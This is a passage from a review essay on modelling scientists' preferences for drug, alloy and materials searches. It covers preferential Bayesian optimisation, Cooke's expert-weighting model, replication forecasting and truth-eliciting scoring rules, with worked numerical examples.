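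The result suggests that knowing chemistry was not enough to reproduce these chemists' preferences. Mirza and colleagues propose training language models on such preferences directly. They tested models from 2024, which newer ones have far surpassed, so their result is weak evidence about what current models can do.

### Separate weights for each chemist

Pooling is not the only way to learn from several chemists. Nahal, Heinonen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Models of Chemist Preferences for Human-in-the-Loop Assisted Drug Discovery*, gave each chemist a separate set of weights. The probability that chemist j likes molecule x depends on a weighted sum of its properties:

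P(j likes x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ wⱼₖ gₖ(x)))

Here gₖ(x) is property k of the molecule and wⱼₖ is its weight for chemist j. The method assumes that most weights are close to zero unless the answers suggest otherwise, and reports a range of plausible values for each weight. A reader can therefore see what a chemist seems to care about and how uncertain that conclusion is.

Three experts rated 150 generated molecules as potential binders to a dopamine receptor, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers counted scores above 50 as likes and used ten properties to explain them. Predicted activity at the receptor mattered to all three, which is unsurprising because the software displayed it next to each molecule. Their other preferences differed, and a pooled score would have blended them. The first expert's ratings varied with undesirable substructures, the second's with solubility in fat, and the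 third's with ease of synthesis.

The weights matched the experts' own explanations better than the weights from two standard methods did, and Nahal and colleagues treat this match as evidence that the interpretation is accurate. That test is questionable because the fragment study found that chemists' explanations could be poor guides to their choices. The experts also co-authored the paper. The researchers held out no data for testing, so nobody knows how well the weights would predict ratings of new molecules. A random forest, a standard method, fitted the ratings somewhat more accurately but was harder to interpret.

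### From preferences to laboratory results

Novartis was already using MolSkill in several drug projects by 2023, mainly to filter long lists of molecules without manual inspection. Other researchers have used it in place of people. *E-GuARD* (Palmacci, Nahal and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict which molecules interfere with laboratory tests and give false results. The system generates 25,000 molecules per round and selects 250 to add to its training data. Two of its five selection methods add a MolSkill score, as simulated expert feedback, to the prediction model's score.

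The system as a whole at least doubled one measure of how well the models find interfering molecules, compared with models trained without any generated molecules. This comparison does not show how much MolSkill contributed. Using MolSkill here also carries a risk, because the generator is designed to find molecules that disrupt tests, for example by reacting with proteins, and the NIBR filters may have excluded many such molecules from MolSkill's training data.

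There appears to be no published test of whether molecules with good MolSkill scores do better in the laboratory, or whether project teams would have chosen them. The original researchers left such a test to future work. *Back to the future of lead optimization* (Mas, Filoche-Rommé and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could be used for one. It replays old projects from the drug company Sanofi one round at a time. Each round, a selection rule can choose only from molecules that had appeared in the project by that date. The software then reveals the chosen molecules' laboratory results, updates its predictions and moves forward one to three months. At the end, the researchers check how many of the project's best molecules the rule found while selecting fewer molecules than the real team did.

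They demonstrated the method on four projects with between 388 and 1,015 molecules each. None of the 19 selection rules they list was learned from chemists' preferences, but MolSkill could be added to the list. The comparison would still depend on a formula for "best", which in the largest project gave binding strength three times the weight of solubility.

A replay would probably also underestimate MolSkill's usefulness. The replay can include only molecules that the company made, because the others have no results. Chemists had already rejected many unattractive ideas by then, so MolSkill would be ranking only those that remained. To find out whether the chemists' first impressions were right, a company would have to make and test some of the molecules that MolSkill ranks poorly.

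## Scoring functions revised during drug and alloy searches

MolSkill's scores stopped changing when its training ended, but a search for a drug or an alloy can last for months. During that time, scientists may find that their goal has changed or that they described it poorly. Several research groups have built systems that keep collecting an expert's judgments during the search and update the scoring function accordingly.

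### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a way of choosing experiments when each one is expensive. A statistical model, often a Gaussian process as in the dune study, predicts the results of untried experiments, and software picks one that looks promising or informative. The standard method needs a number to maximise, such as the yield of a reaction. Preferential Bayesian optimisation suits an expert who can't supply such a number but can say which of two options is better. It repeats four steps:

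1. Model the properties. From the molecules measured so far, the software predicts the properties of the rest, such as how strongly each would bind to a protein.
2. Model the preferences. The software fits a utility function of those properties to the expert's pairwise comparisons, often with the Bradley–Terry model.
3. Choose the next experiment. The software combines the two models and picks the molecules most worth measuring.
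4. Choose the next question. The software picks a pair for the expert to compare, usually from the leading candidates, because knowing which of two hopeless molecules is better rarely helps the search.

The choice of experiment should account for errors in both the model that predicts molecular properties and the model of the chemist's preferences. Suppose a chemist gives a molecule a utility of 1 if its binding energy is −9 kcal/mol or lower (lower is stronger) and 0 otherwise. The software predicts −9.2 for one molecule, with a standard deviation of 1. The predicted value alone would give a utility of 1, but the molecule has only a 58% chance of meeting the threshold, so its expected utility is 0.58. Uncertainty about the chemist's preferences can raise a molecule's score. If molecule A has an estimated utility of 2.0 ± 0.2 and molecule B has 1.7 ± 0.8, a rule that adds one standard deviation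 picks B, by 2.5 to 2.2, because B might be much better.

Because the two models are separate, past measurements remain valid if the chemist decides that solubility matters more than they first thought. The software only has to refit the preference model.

### One chemist and 100,000 molecules

In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025) used this method in CheapVS, a system that searches a library for molecules that might bind to a given protein. Its "experiment" is a docking calculation, which estimates how tightly a molecule fits the protein. The researchers tested the system on EGFR, a protein involved in some cancers, and DRD2, a dopamine receptor in the brain. For each target, they counted how many known drugs the system found among 100,000 molecules.

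CheapVS started with a random 1% of the library and added 0.5% in each of ten rounds, so it examined 6% in all. A chemist compared 200 pairs at a time, looking at drawings of the molecules and their property values. The 2,200 comparisons took about ten hours, or 16 seconds each. For EGFR, the properties were binding strength, molecular weight, solubility in fat, and how long the molecule would last in the body. For DRD2, polar surface area, predicted liver damage, and predicted ability to enter the brain replaced the last two.

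| Target | Known drugs | Expected from a random 6% | Found by CheapVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGFR | 37 | 2 | up to 16 |
| DRD2 | 58 | 3 or 4 | up to 37 |

The paper's conclusion gives the DRD2 result as 36 of 57. A search that considered only binding strength found about 22% of the EGFR drugs, roughly half as many as CheapVS. For DRD2, after about 1,200 molecules, it had found none of the drugs and CheapVS had found more than 60%.

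Finding known drugs is better evidence than matching the chemist's own answers, because the known drugs are a standard independent of the model. But it doesn't show how much the chemist contributed. CheapVS used four or five properties, while its rival used one. A fixed formula with equal weights on the same properties might have done as well, as equal weights did in the psychologists' comparisons of experts with simple models. Dang and colleagues also checked that known drugs differed from other molecules on the chosen properties, so the choice of properties may itself have helped to find the drugs. A chemist who sees drawings of the molecules may also recognise a famous drug. The evidence comes from one chemist, with two runs for EGFR and one for DRD2.

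The results depended heavily on the quality of the property model. The search found the 16 EGFR drugs using Vina, a standard docking program. With two other docking methods, the share of known drugs found fell from about 42% to 30% and 10%.

The preference model correctly predicted about 80% of held-out comparisons for EGFR, compared with 61% for a linear model that gave each property a single weight and 74% for one that allowed for combinations of up to four properties. How much the chemist valued one property therefore seems to have depended on the others. Part of the gap may arise simply because a straight line can't represent a preference for an intermediate molecular weight.

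### Correcting a molecule generator

In *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design*, Sundin, Voronov and colleagues (2022) worked with REINVENT, an open-source program that generates molecules and trains itself to produce ones with high scores. Chemists normally adjust its scoring function by trial and error, looking at a batch of molecules, changing some settings and running the program again. The researchers instead tried to learn the settings from the chemist's reactions to the molecules.

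In their first method, the chemist lists the properties that matter, gives each a weight, and guesses its acceptable range. A curve φ for each property is close to 1 inside the range and close to 0 outside it, and the score is

S(x) = φ₁(x)^w₁ × φ₂(x)^w₂ × … × φₙ(x)^wₙ

with weights that add up to 1. This is a weighted geometric mean, like QED. The chemist marks molecules as good or not good, and the model assumes that the chance of "good" is S(x). Suppose the upper limit for molecular weight could equally well be 400 or 500. A molecule that weighs 450 and is otherwise ideal might score 0.9 if the limit is 500 and 0.2 if it is 400. If the chemist marks it as good, the probability that the limit is 500 rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. Many such answers narrow down the ranges. The weights stay as the chemist set them.

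Sundin and colleagues tested this method only on a simulated chemist, a modified version of QED that favoured molecules less soluble in fat. They started from deliberately poor ranges and collected 110 answers in each of two rounds. The generated molecules improved in each round. However, the simulated chemist was easy to learn from because QED has the same form as the method's formula. No choice of ranges would make that formula fit the Novartis chemist who accepted certain rings only alongside an acid group.

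Their other method uses a Gaussian process to build a new part of the scoring function from ratings alone. The researchers tested it on activity at DRD2. They first simulated the chemist with a model trained on a large public set of activity data, adding random errors to its answers in some runs. Then a real medicinal chemist, one of the co-authors, rated 100 molecules from 1 to 5 in each of three runs. The software chose which molecules to ask about by Thompson sampling, which randomly draws one of the scoring functions that fit the answers so far and picks the molecule that function ranks highest.

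| Who answered | Number of answers | Average predicted activity of new molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated chemist, no errors | under 70 | 0.6 |
| Simulated chemist, no errors | under 170 | nearly 0.8 |
| Simulated chemist, moderate errors | under 110 | 0.6 |
| Simulated chemist, severe errors | under 190 | 0.6 |
| Real chemist, mean of three runs | 100 | 0.52 (from 0.18) |

Results with the real chemist varied widely around the average. Activity rose from 0.33 to 0.85 in the best run but did not improve in another, which the researchers attribute to an unlucky set of starting molecules. The chemist found the best run easier to judge because it contained more active molecules. Feedback may therefore work worst early in a hard search, before any good molecules have been found.

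Whether a molecule is active at the DRD2 receptor is a question of fact, and the researchers graded the results with a model of that activity. The runs with the real chemist therefore tested whether software can learn what a chemist knows about DRD2, not what the chemist wants. The method that corrects a chemist's stated goals was not tested with a real chemist.

### An alloy search with a simulated expert

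In *Towards Autonomous Experimentation*, Khatamsaz, Wagner and colleagues (2025) search for the problem formulation itself. Their example is an alloy of molybdenum, niobium, titanium, vanadium and tungsten for turbine blades. Each formulation is a set of coefficients that determines how strongly the search favours each of four properties. The software solves one formulation to produce an alloy and records how much the expert likes it. A Gaussian process then predicts which formulation to solve next, on the assumption that similar coefficients lead to alloys of similar value.

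The researchers intend a real expert to compare pairs of alloys. For the demonstration they replaced the expert with a formula, which adds up four utility curves:

| Property | Utility curve | Weight | Best alloy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ductility (Cauchy pressure) | rises steeply up to 70 GPa, then more slowly | 1.5 | 91.4 GPa |
| Yield strength | S-shaped, with 99% of its value reached at 200 MPa | 1.3 | 206.6 MPa |
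| Density | falls as density rises, to half at 9 g/cm³; no gain below 8 | 1 | 7.8 g/cm³ |
| Solidification range | falls in a straight line as the range widens | 1 | 44.7 K |

The curves are based on the group's experience with real alloy projects. Because the strength curve flattens at about 200 MPa, the best alloy is only slightly stronger than that. In 30 simulated searches, most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

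Simulated experts let researchers repeat a test 30 times, set a known error rate and count how many answers an algorithm needs, none of which is practical with a real metallurgist. But in this test the same formula was used to answer the questions and to score the result, so a high utility shows only that the software can find the formula's maximum. The test could not show whether a metallurgist would have rejected the winning alloy, for example because it corrodes. The simulated preferences also stayed fixed throughout, although Khatamsaz and colleagues proposed the method largely because real preferences change.

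### A formula for informative measurements

Some experiments have no property to maximise, because the aim is to understand how a material behaves. Carbone, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Emulating Expert Insight*, propose a "scientific value function" for such cases. It rests on the idea that an expert who is mapping a material will measure most densely where the results change fastest. The value of measurement i is

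U(i) = Σⱼ g(yᵢ, yⱼ) × exp(−½ h(xᵢ, xⱼ)² / hₘᵢₙ(xᵢ)²)

Here g is the difference between two results, h is the distance between the conditions that produced them, and hₘᵢₙ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. Suppose a scientist measures a sample at 100, 110, 120 and 130 °C and gets 0, 0, 1 and 1. The measurement at 110 °C has a value of 0.74 because the neighbouring measurement at 120 °C gave a different result. The one at 100 °C has a value of only 0.15. Bayesian optimisation then directs new measurements towards the jump between 110 and 120 °C.

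In two simulations, this reduced the map's error roughly tenfold compared with an evenly spaced grid. On data from barium titanate, whose phase changes are subtle, the basic formula only matched the grid. When the researchers measured differences with a neural network trained to recognise the phases, the software did concentrate on the transitions, but the grid reconstructed the overall composition at least as well.

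Carbone and colleagues say the function replicates the judgment of human experts, but they wrote the formula themselves and did not fit it to experts' choices or compare it with them. They could have done so with their last example, a set of 375 nanoparticle experiments in which specialists followed a grid but sometimes intervened by hand. Those interventions would have shown what the specialists found worth measuring, but the researchers used the function only to colour a chart of the results. The formula also does not account for hypotheses, which guided the geoscientists' later choices in the dune study, and it would give a high value to a faulty measurement simply for being different.

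### Objectives that scientists changed

The alloy researchers' best evidence that preferences change comes from a real project, which some of them had worked on, to develop tungsten alloys for use above 2,000 °C. The team began with minimum requirements for tungsten content, crystal structure and strength, and a limit on the solidification range to prevent cracking. These proved inadequate, so for the second batch the team raised the required melting temperature and added tests of ductility. For the third, it lowered the required strength from 50 to 40 MPa to leave room for more ductile alloys. For the fourth, it replaced simple pass marks with a combined score. For the fifth, it allowed rhenium as an ingredient, added measures of printability and updated its model of strength.

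Of the three revisions, only lowering the strength requirement changed what the team would accept. Adding rhenium changed the options, and the new strength model changed the predictions. A system that treated all three as new preferences would make incorrect inferences about the team's preferences from the other two.

Chemists also changed a goal in a self-driving laboratory, where robots carry out experiments that software selects. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that sets up and supervises such searches. An operator asked it to optimise a light-driven reaction for yield and greener conditions. The agent wrote its own green score, with penalties for catalyst, reagents and light. After 20 valid experiments, the operator narrowed the goal to yield alone, and the agent carried over all the earlier results. Within three more experiments,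 the best yield rose from 48.5% to 58.8%, while the green score fell from 82.5 to 74.4.

The main text gives no reason for the change. The operator may have stopped caring about greenness, distrusted the agent's formula, or wanted to see how high the yield could go. The result doesn't show which reason applied, because anyone who gives yield more than 44% of the weight would also prefer the new conditions under the original goal.

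Möller and colleagues also report a fault unrelated to the search's goal. In a search for a liquid whose droplets meet a surface at 65°, the software recorded failures as 180°. One such entry, for a mixture the robot could not make, kept the next eight suggestions below 20% ethanol. Two later failures, caused by a misplaced light, penalised mixtures close to the best found so far. The agent eventually noticed the problem and proposed treating failures as missing data.

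In other systems, software proposes the new objectives. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system in which language models examine each batch of designs, look for weaknesses and write new scoring functions. Scientists can take part or leave it to run alone. In a search for antibiotics, a version with fixed objectives over-optimised predicted activity and produced molecules that looked little like drugs. When scientists took part, they objected that the molecules would be hard to make, and SAGA revised its objectives accordingly. Molecules from the revised searches passed more of the researchers' checks, but those checks included drug-likeness and ease of synthesis, which the revisions had added as objectives. Of 28 molecules the team made, four strongly inhibited bacteria when combined with a substance that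 weakens the cell's outer membrane, and one of those four showed minimal toxicity to human cells at its effective dose. The team reports no such laboratory test of molecules from the fixed objectives, so it is unclear how much the revisions contributed to these results.

Microscopy researchers have mostly argued for adjustable objectives. *PATHFINDER* (2026) notes that new data or a colleague's advice can change which objects an operator finds interesting, and proposes a reward that the operator can update during the experiment. *A dynamic Bayesian optimized active recommender system for curiosity-driven Human-in-the-loop automated experiments* (2023) describes an earlier system in which the operator builds a target by voting on the first few spectra, and the target then stays fixed for the rest of the search.

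Kalinin (2026), in *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy*, replayed existing data and found that searching for the strongest response and learning how structure determines the response favour different models and measuring strategies. An operator who switches between these aims during a run may need to replace the whole method rather than just change the reward. Kalinin also asks whether the statistic that software optimises represents the progress the scientist wants, which tuning cannot determine.

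### Wrong weights, changed minds and noisy answers

Revision works well for correcting a wrong initial weight. Suppose a chemist starts with weights of 0.8 on binding and 0.2 on solubility. Molecule A scores 0.9 on binding and 0.2 on solubility, and molecule B scores 0.6 and 0.8. The formula ranks A higher, by 0.76 to 0.64. If the chemist consistently chooses B, the weight on binding must be below two thirds, and choices between further pairs will narrow the range.

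A preference model cannot account for a property missing from its inputs, however many pairs of molecules the chemist compares. CheapVS shows the chemist a drawing of each molecule but gives its preference model only the listed properties. If the chemist rejects a molecule because of a reactive group in the drawing, the model can only fit the rejection to a listed property, such as the molecule's weight.

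Changes of mind are even harder to model. Sundin and colleagues assume that the chemist's goal stays the same throughout. Suppose a chemist picks the lighter of two otherwise equal molecules 60 times, changes their mind, and then picks the heavier one 20 times. A model that counts all the answers equally would still predict a 75% chance that the chemist picks the lighter molecule. Giving recent answers more influence makes the model adapt faster, but also makes it more sensitive to random mistakes.

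Repeating questions can help distinguish a real change of mind from an inconsistent answer. Suppose a chemist used to prefer A to B, has a 10% chance of having changed their mind, and gives an answer that contradicts their current preference 20% of the time. If the chemist now picks B, the probability of a real change is 31%. It rises to 64% if they pick B a second time and 88% after a third, provided that they aren't remembering their earlier answers. If a chemist reverses only the pairs in which solubility was at stake, they have probably changed their mind about solubility, whereas reversals across all kinds of pairs suggest fatigue or guesswork. At the pace of the CheapVS chemist, repeating a tenth of the 2,200 comparisons would have taken about an hour.

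## Expert panels weighted by scoring rules

When a chemist who used to prefer molecule A starts to prefer B, the chemist may have learned that A is unlikely to work, or may have decided that a drug like A would be less useful. An expert's priority for an option combines these two judgments. In the simplest case, where failure is worth nothing and all options cost the same,

priority = p × v

where p is the probability that the option succeeds and v is what success would be worth. Suppose one geologist gives lake beds on Mars a 10% chance of containing organic molecules and values a find at 50 points. Another gives them a 50% chance and values a find at 10. Both arrive at a priority of 5 and would vote for the same drill site. After rovers have drilled 20 such sites, the number of finds will show whose probability was closer, but it will never show whether a find is worth 50 points or 10.

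### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule, as the first section noted, gives forecasters their best average score for honesty. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) treats the score as a penalty, and calls a rule strictly proper if stating anything other than one's true belief raises the expected penalty. The best-known example is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a penalty of

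p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p. Reporting anything other than the true belief therefore raises the expected penalty, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

Absolute error, the plain distance between q and y, looks just as reasonable but isn't proper. For a forecaster who believes 0.7, the expected penalties are:

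| Stated probability | Brier score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out that this theory assumes an expert who maximises expected utility, with the score as the payoff. That assumption can fail if only the best of fifty forecasters wins a prize, since an extreme forecast may then be the better gamble, or if a scientist wants an experiment approved badly enough to accept a poor score. A proper rule also can't make an honest forecaster well informed, so analysts need a track record to judge how good the forecasts are.

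### Cooke's classical model

Public agencies often need estimates of things nobody can measure in time, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which combines experts' estimates according to their track records. The experts first answer seed questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four bins, and over many questions the true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

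The calibration score measures how well an expert meets this standard. If sₖ is the share of true values that fell into bin k, pₖ is the share that should have, and N is the number of questions, the analyst computes

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

and looks up how often a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the calibration score, C.

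An expert can be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so experts also receive an information score, I. This is the average over all questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ), where rₖ is the share of the question's scale that bin k covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who places the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles at 5, 50 and 95 scores 0, because these estimates spread the probability evenly. Narrower estimates of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, and 45, 50 and 55 score 1.76.

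An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. Suppose two experts answer ten questions each and both pass the cut-off:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration (C) | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information (I) | 1.15 | 1.76 |
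| C × I | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Weight | 84% | 16% |

If A then gives an eruption a 30% chance and B gives it 60%, the panel's combined estimate is 35%, compared with 45% under equal weights. B's narrower ranges only slightly offset the two extra misses. If B had missed three times on each side instead of twice, B's calibration score would fall to 0.002 and B's weight to less than 1%.

Weights on real panels can be just as lopsided. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports a panel on terrorism and conflict in which six of the eight experts received no weight. The other two had calibration scores of 0.083 and 0.015 and similar information scores, so they received 86% and 14% of the weight. Because weights are relative to the rest of the panel, an expert can receive a large one without doing well.

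The product of the two scores is proper only in a long-run sense, over many questions. Cooke prefers it to the sum of Brier scores because an expert who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads on every toss gets the same total whether 100 tosses produce 50 heads or 100. This is a good reason not to test calibration with the total, but a weaker reason not to compare experts by it, since after 100 heads an expert who had said 90% each time would have a far better total.

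### Performance weights against equal weights

Experts differ greatly on the calibration test. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) collected 49 studies with 516 experts, of whom only 133 had a calibration score above 0.05. To test whether luck explained the differences, they randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which creates panels where nobody is consistently better than anyone else. If the differences were only luck, a real panel's average calibration should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate, though, that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

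It is harder to show that the weights improve the panel's answers. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when they scored both on the questions used to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes an earlier comparison of this kind because it reused those questions and judged the result by the classical model's own score.

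Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split, so that weights were never tested on the questions used to set them. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 in the larger collection.

Both results still depend on the model's own score, and the short tests may favour the information part of that score over the calibration part. With ten seed questions, only two are left for testing. Colson and Cooke calculate that calibration scores can then differ by a factor of 31, which they consider ample. But the calibration scores of the best and worst experts in a full study generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, so on a short test poor calibration lowers the overall score much less and information has more effect on the result. In the 49 studies, the performance-weighted panels scored better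 overall because they were more informative, although they were slightly less well calibrated on the test questions than the equally weighted panels (0.43 against 0.54 on average).

Other researchers tested the weights by leaving out one question at a time. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke argue that this method is biased against performance weights. Leaving out a question shifts weight towards the experts who answered it badly. For example, suppose two experts give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of heads, and the tosses so far are half heads and half tails. Both experts predicted the tosses equally well, so they get equal weight. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert's weight becomes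 four times the second's, and the panel gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%.

Researchers also dispute whether seed questions can identify the better experts. The best-known critics are Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports that they consider ten questions too few and calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Cooke (2015) replied, in a paper also titled *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, that they had ignored the extensive public data on experts' performance.

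Calleo adds that seed questions are often related. If eight of them ask for the number of terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year, one worldwide surge can make a well-calibrated expert miss all eight. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 questions in each of three panels carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Correcting for this in the terrorism panel reduced the leading expert's weight from 86% to 78%. In Calleo's simulations, however, the uncorrected weights did not harm the panel's answers, because most of the penalised experts were badly calibrated.

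Performance weights probably help when a panel includes one very good expert. Cooke and colleagues found that the performance-weighted panel's score on new questions was 2.1 times that of the equally weighted panel when the best expert's calibration was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times otherwise. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) similarly reports that, for panels of language models, equal weights were competitive when all the models were strong, and Cooke's method helped most when some were unreliable.

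### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Scientists can also forecast the results of studies, a task closer to choosing what to investigate. Most of the evidence comes from replications in the social and behavioural sciences, where researchers repeat a published study with new data. In a survey, forecasters state the probability that the finding will replicate. In a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay out only if it does. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, the market's forecast is 70%.

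*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled 103 findings from four such projects. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* gives the share of correct forecasts, counting any price above 50% as a prediction of success. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* tested a different method on 25 findings. Small groups discussed each claim before the researchers combined their estimates. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* covers early research on the pandemic.

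The latest large test comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that SCORE tried to replicate 164 papers and succeeded for 49% of them. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares forecasts with the results of 37 of these replications.

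| Findings | Markets | Surveys | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pooled projects | 73% | 66% | – |
| 25 findings from earlier projects | – | – | 84% |
| COVID-19 preprints | 69% | 72% | – |
| SCORE | 73% (with surveys) | – | 68% |

The SCORE figures are medians over several ways of combining the forecasts. The Center for Open Science quotes 76% and 78%, each method's result on its best-performing metric.

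Forecasters tend to be too optimistic. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of whether classic psychology experiments would replicate. The markets implied that 70% would replicate and the survey implied 65%, but only 57% did. The correlation with outcomes was 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for survey answers, compared with 0.58 and 0.56 in the pooled projects. With only 28 studies, these estimates are very uncertain.

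Much of what the forecasters know may already be in the published statistics. For the COVID-19 preprints, the organisers set each market's starting price from the original study's p-value. Those starting prices were right 76% of the time, but accuracy fell to 69% after trading. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares markets with a simple statistical measure on 70 studies. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.220 for the markets and 0.216 for the statistical measure. Neither was much better than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25.

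Machine forecasts have a mixed record. None of the three automated systems in SCORE was consistently effective. In a separate public competition described by the Center for Open Science, none of the ten teams beat a Brier score of 0.25 in the first round, but every team's best model did in the second. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites newer work in which the combined forecasts of many language models match or approach those of human crowds.

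*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The forecasters overestimated the effects of the treatments, but their average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger. Academics did slightly better than others, but expertise in the field made no difference, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Some forecasters did well across many studies. A laboratory that wants good probabilities should therefore look for people with a record of accurate forecasts, who may not be its most senior specialists.

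Choosing which study to run takes more than an accurate estimate of its chance of success. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest giving priority to the replications whose results researchers are least sure about, since we learn little from a result that everyone expects. Ranking studies by their chance of success would instead favor those most expected to succeed. And if two studies both have a 50% chance, somebody still has to decide which answer matters more.

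### Judgments that no event can settle

No seed question has a known answer for what a discovery is worth. Researchers have instead looked for ways to reward honest answers by comparing them with other people's. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004), Prelec proposes asking each respondent for an opinion and for a prediction of how many others will share it. The score for giving answer k is

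ln(xₖ / yₖ)

where xₖ is the share of respondents who gave that answer and yₖ is the (geometric) average of the shares they predicted. An answer earns points if it is more common than the group predicted, even if only a minority gives it. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose a large panel of geologists must say whether a lake bed or a lava flow is more worth visiting. They all start out thinking that either 40% or 10% of geologists favour the lava flow, and that the two cases are equally likely. A geologist who favours it takes this as evidence that the view is common, and by Bayes' rule raises the probability of the 40% case to 80%. This geologist expects 34% of the panel to agree, while colleagues who favour the lake bed expect only 22% to choose the lava flow. Their predictions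 are low, so the lava flow will probably prove more popular than the panel predicted. If everyone else is honest, the geologist can expect 0.17 points for saying "lava flow" and −0.12 for joining the majority. A geologist who favours the lake bed also does better by saying so.

Peer prediction, which *Eliciting Informative Feedback* introduced, uses a proper scoring rule more directly. The organiser turns each geologist's answer into a forecast of what a randomly chosen colleague will say, then scores that forecast against the colleague's answer. If the geologist says "lava flow", the forecast gives a 34% chance that the colleague will say "lava flow". If the geologist says "lake bed", the forecast gives that same event a 22% chance. By the formula above, a geologist who favours the lava flow expects a Brier penalty of 0.224 for an honest answer and 0.239 for a false one. *Inducing Honest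 Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) proposes a scoring method for honest peer review, where nobody observes a correct answer either.

Both methods assume that respondents start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and update them by Bayes' rule. This is a strong assumption for scientists from different fields, who may disagree about what their colleagues think. Peer prediction also requires the organiser to know the respondents' starting beliefs.

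Honesty is a member's best strategy only if the others are honest too. In the peer prediction example, if the whole panel agrees to say "lake bed", each member's penalty falls to 0.05, and nobody can lower their own penalty by giving a different answer. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) tries to make honesty the natural choice when several such outcomes are possible.

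Tests of these methods mostly use questions of fact. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) mainly asked people whether they recognised something. The COVID-19 study used a related method, surrogate scoring, to rank forecasters before any results were known. The average forecast of the top five was right 76% of the time, compared with 72% for the average of all forecasts, but its correlation with the outcomes was slightly lower. Such a ranking can be checked later because replications have results.

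Even a perfect incentive for honesty would not stop people from changing their answers or disagreeing with each other, two problems described in earlier sections. Paying the MolSkill chemists for honesty would have encouraged them to report each impression truthfully, including the ones they later reversed. A truth serum would encourage the two Novartis chemists with opposite views on fused rings to state those views, but the company would still have to decide whom to follow. Honest answers would also not settle disagreements between groups with different aims, such as the astronomers who share the Rubin telescope.

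### Forecasting skill and influence over goals

A good forecasting record justifies giving an expert more influence over p but not, by itself, over v, because the record contains no evidence about what is worth discovering. If the panel from the worked example used its weights for whole priorities, expert B's view of what matters would count for 16% because B had drawn some ranges too narrowly on unrelated questions. The classical model also often gives all the weight to one person. That may be sensible for estimating the probability of an eruption, but it would make one scientist's goals those of the whole panel. Since forecasting skill does not depend on expertise in the field, that person might know little about why a question matters to those who study it.

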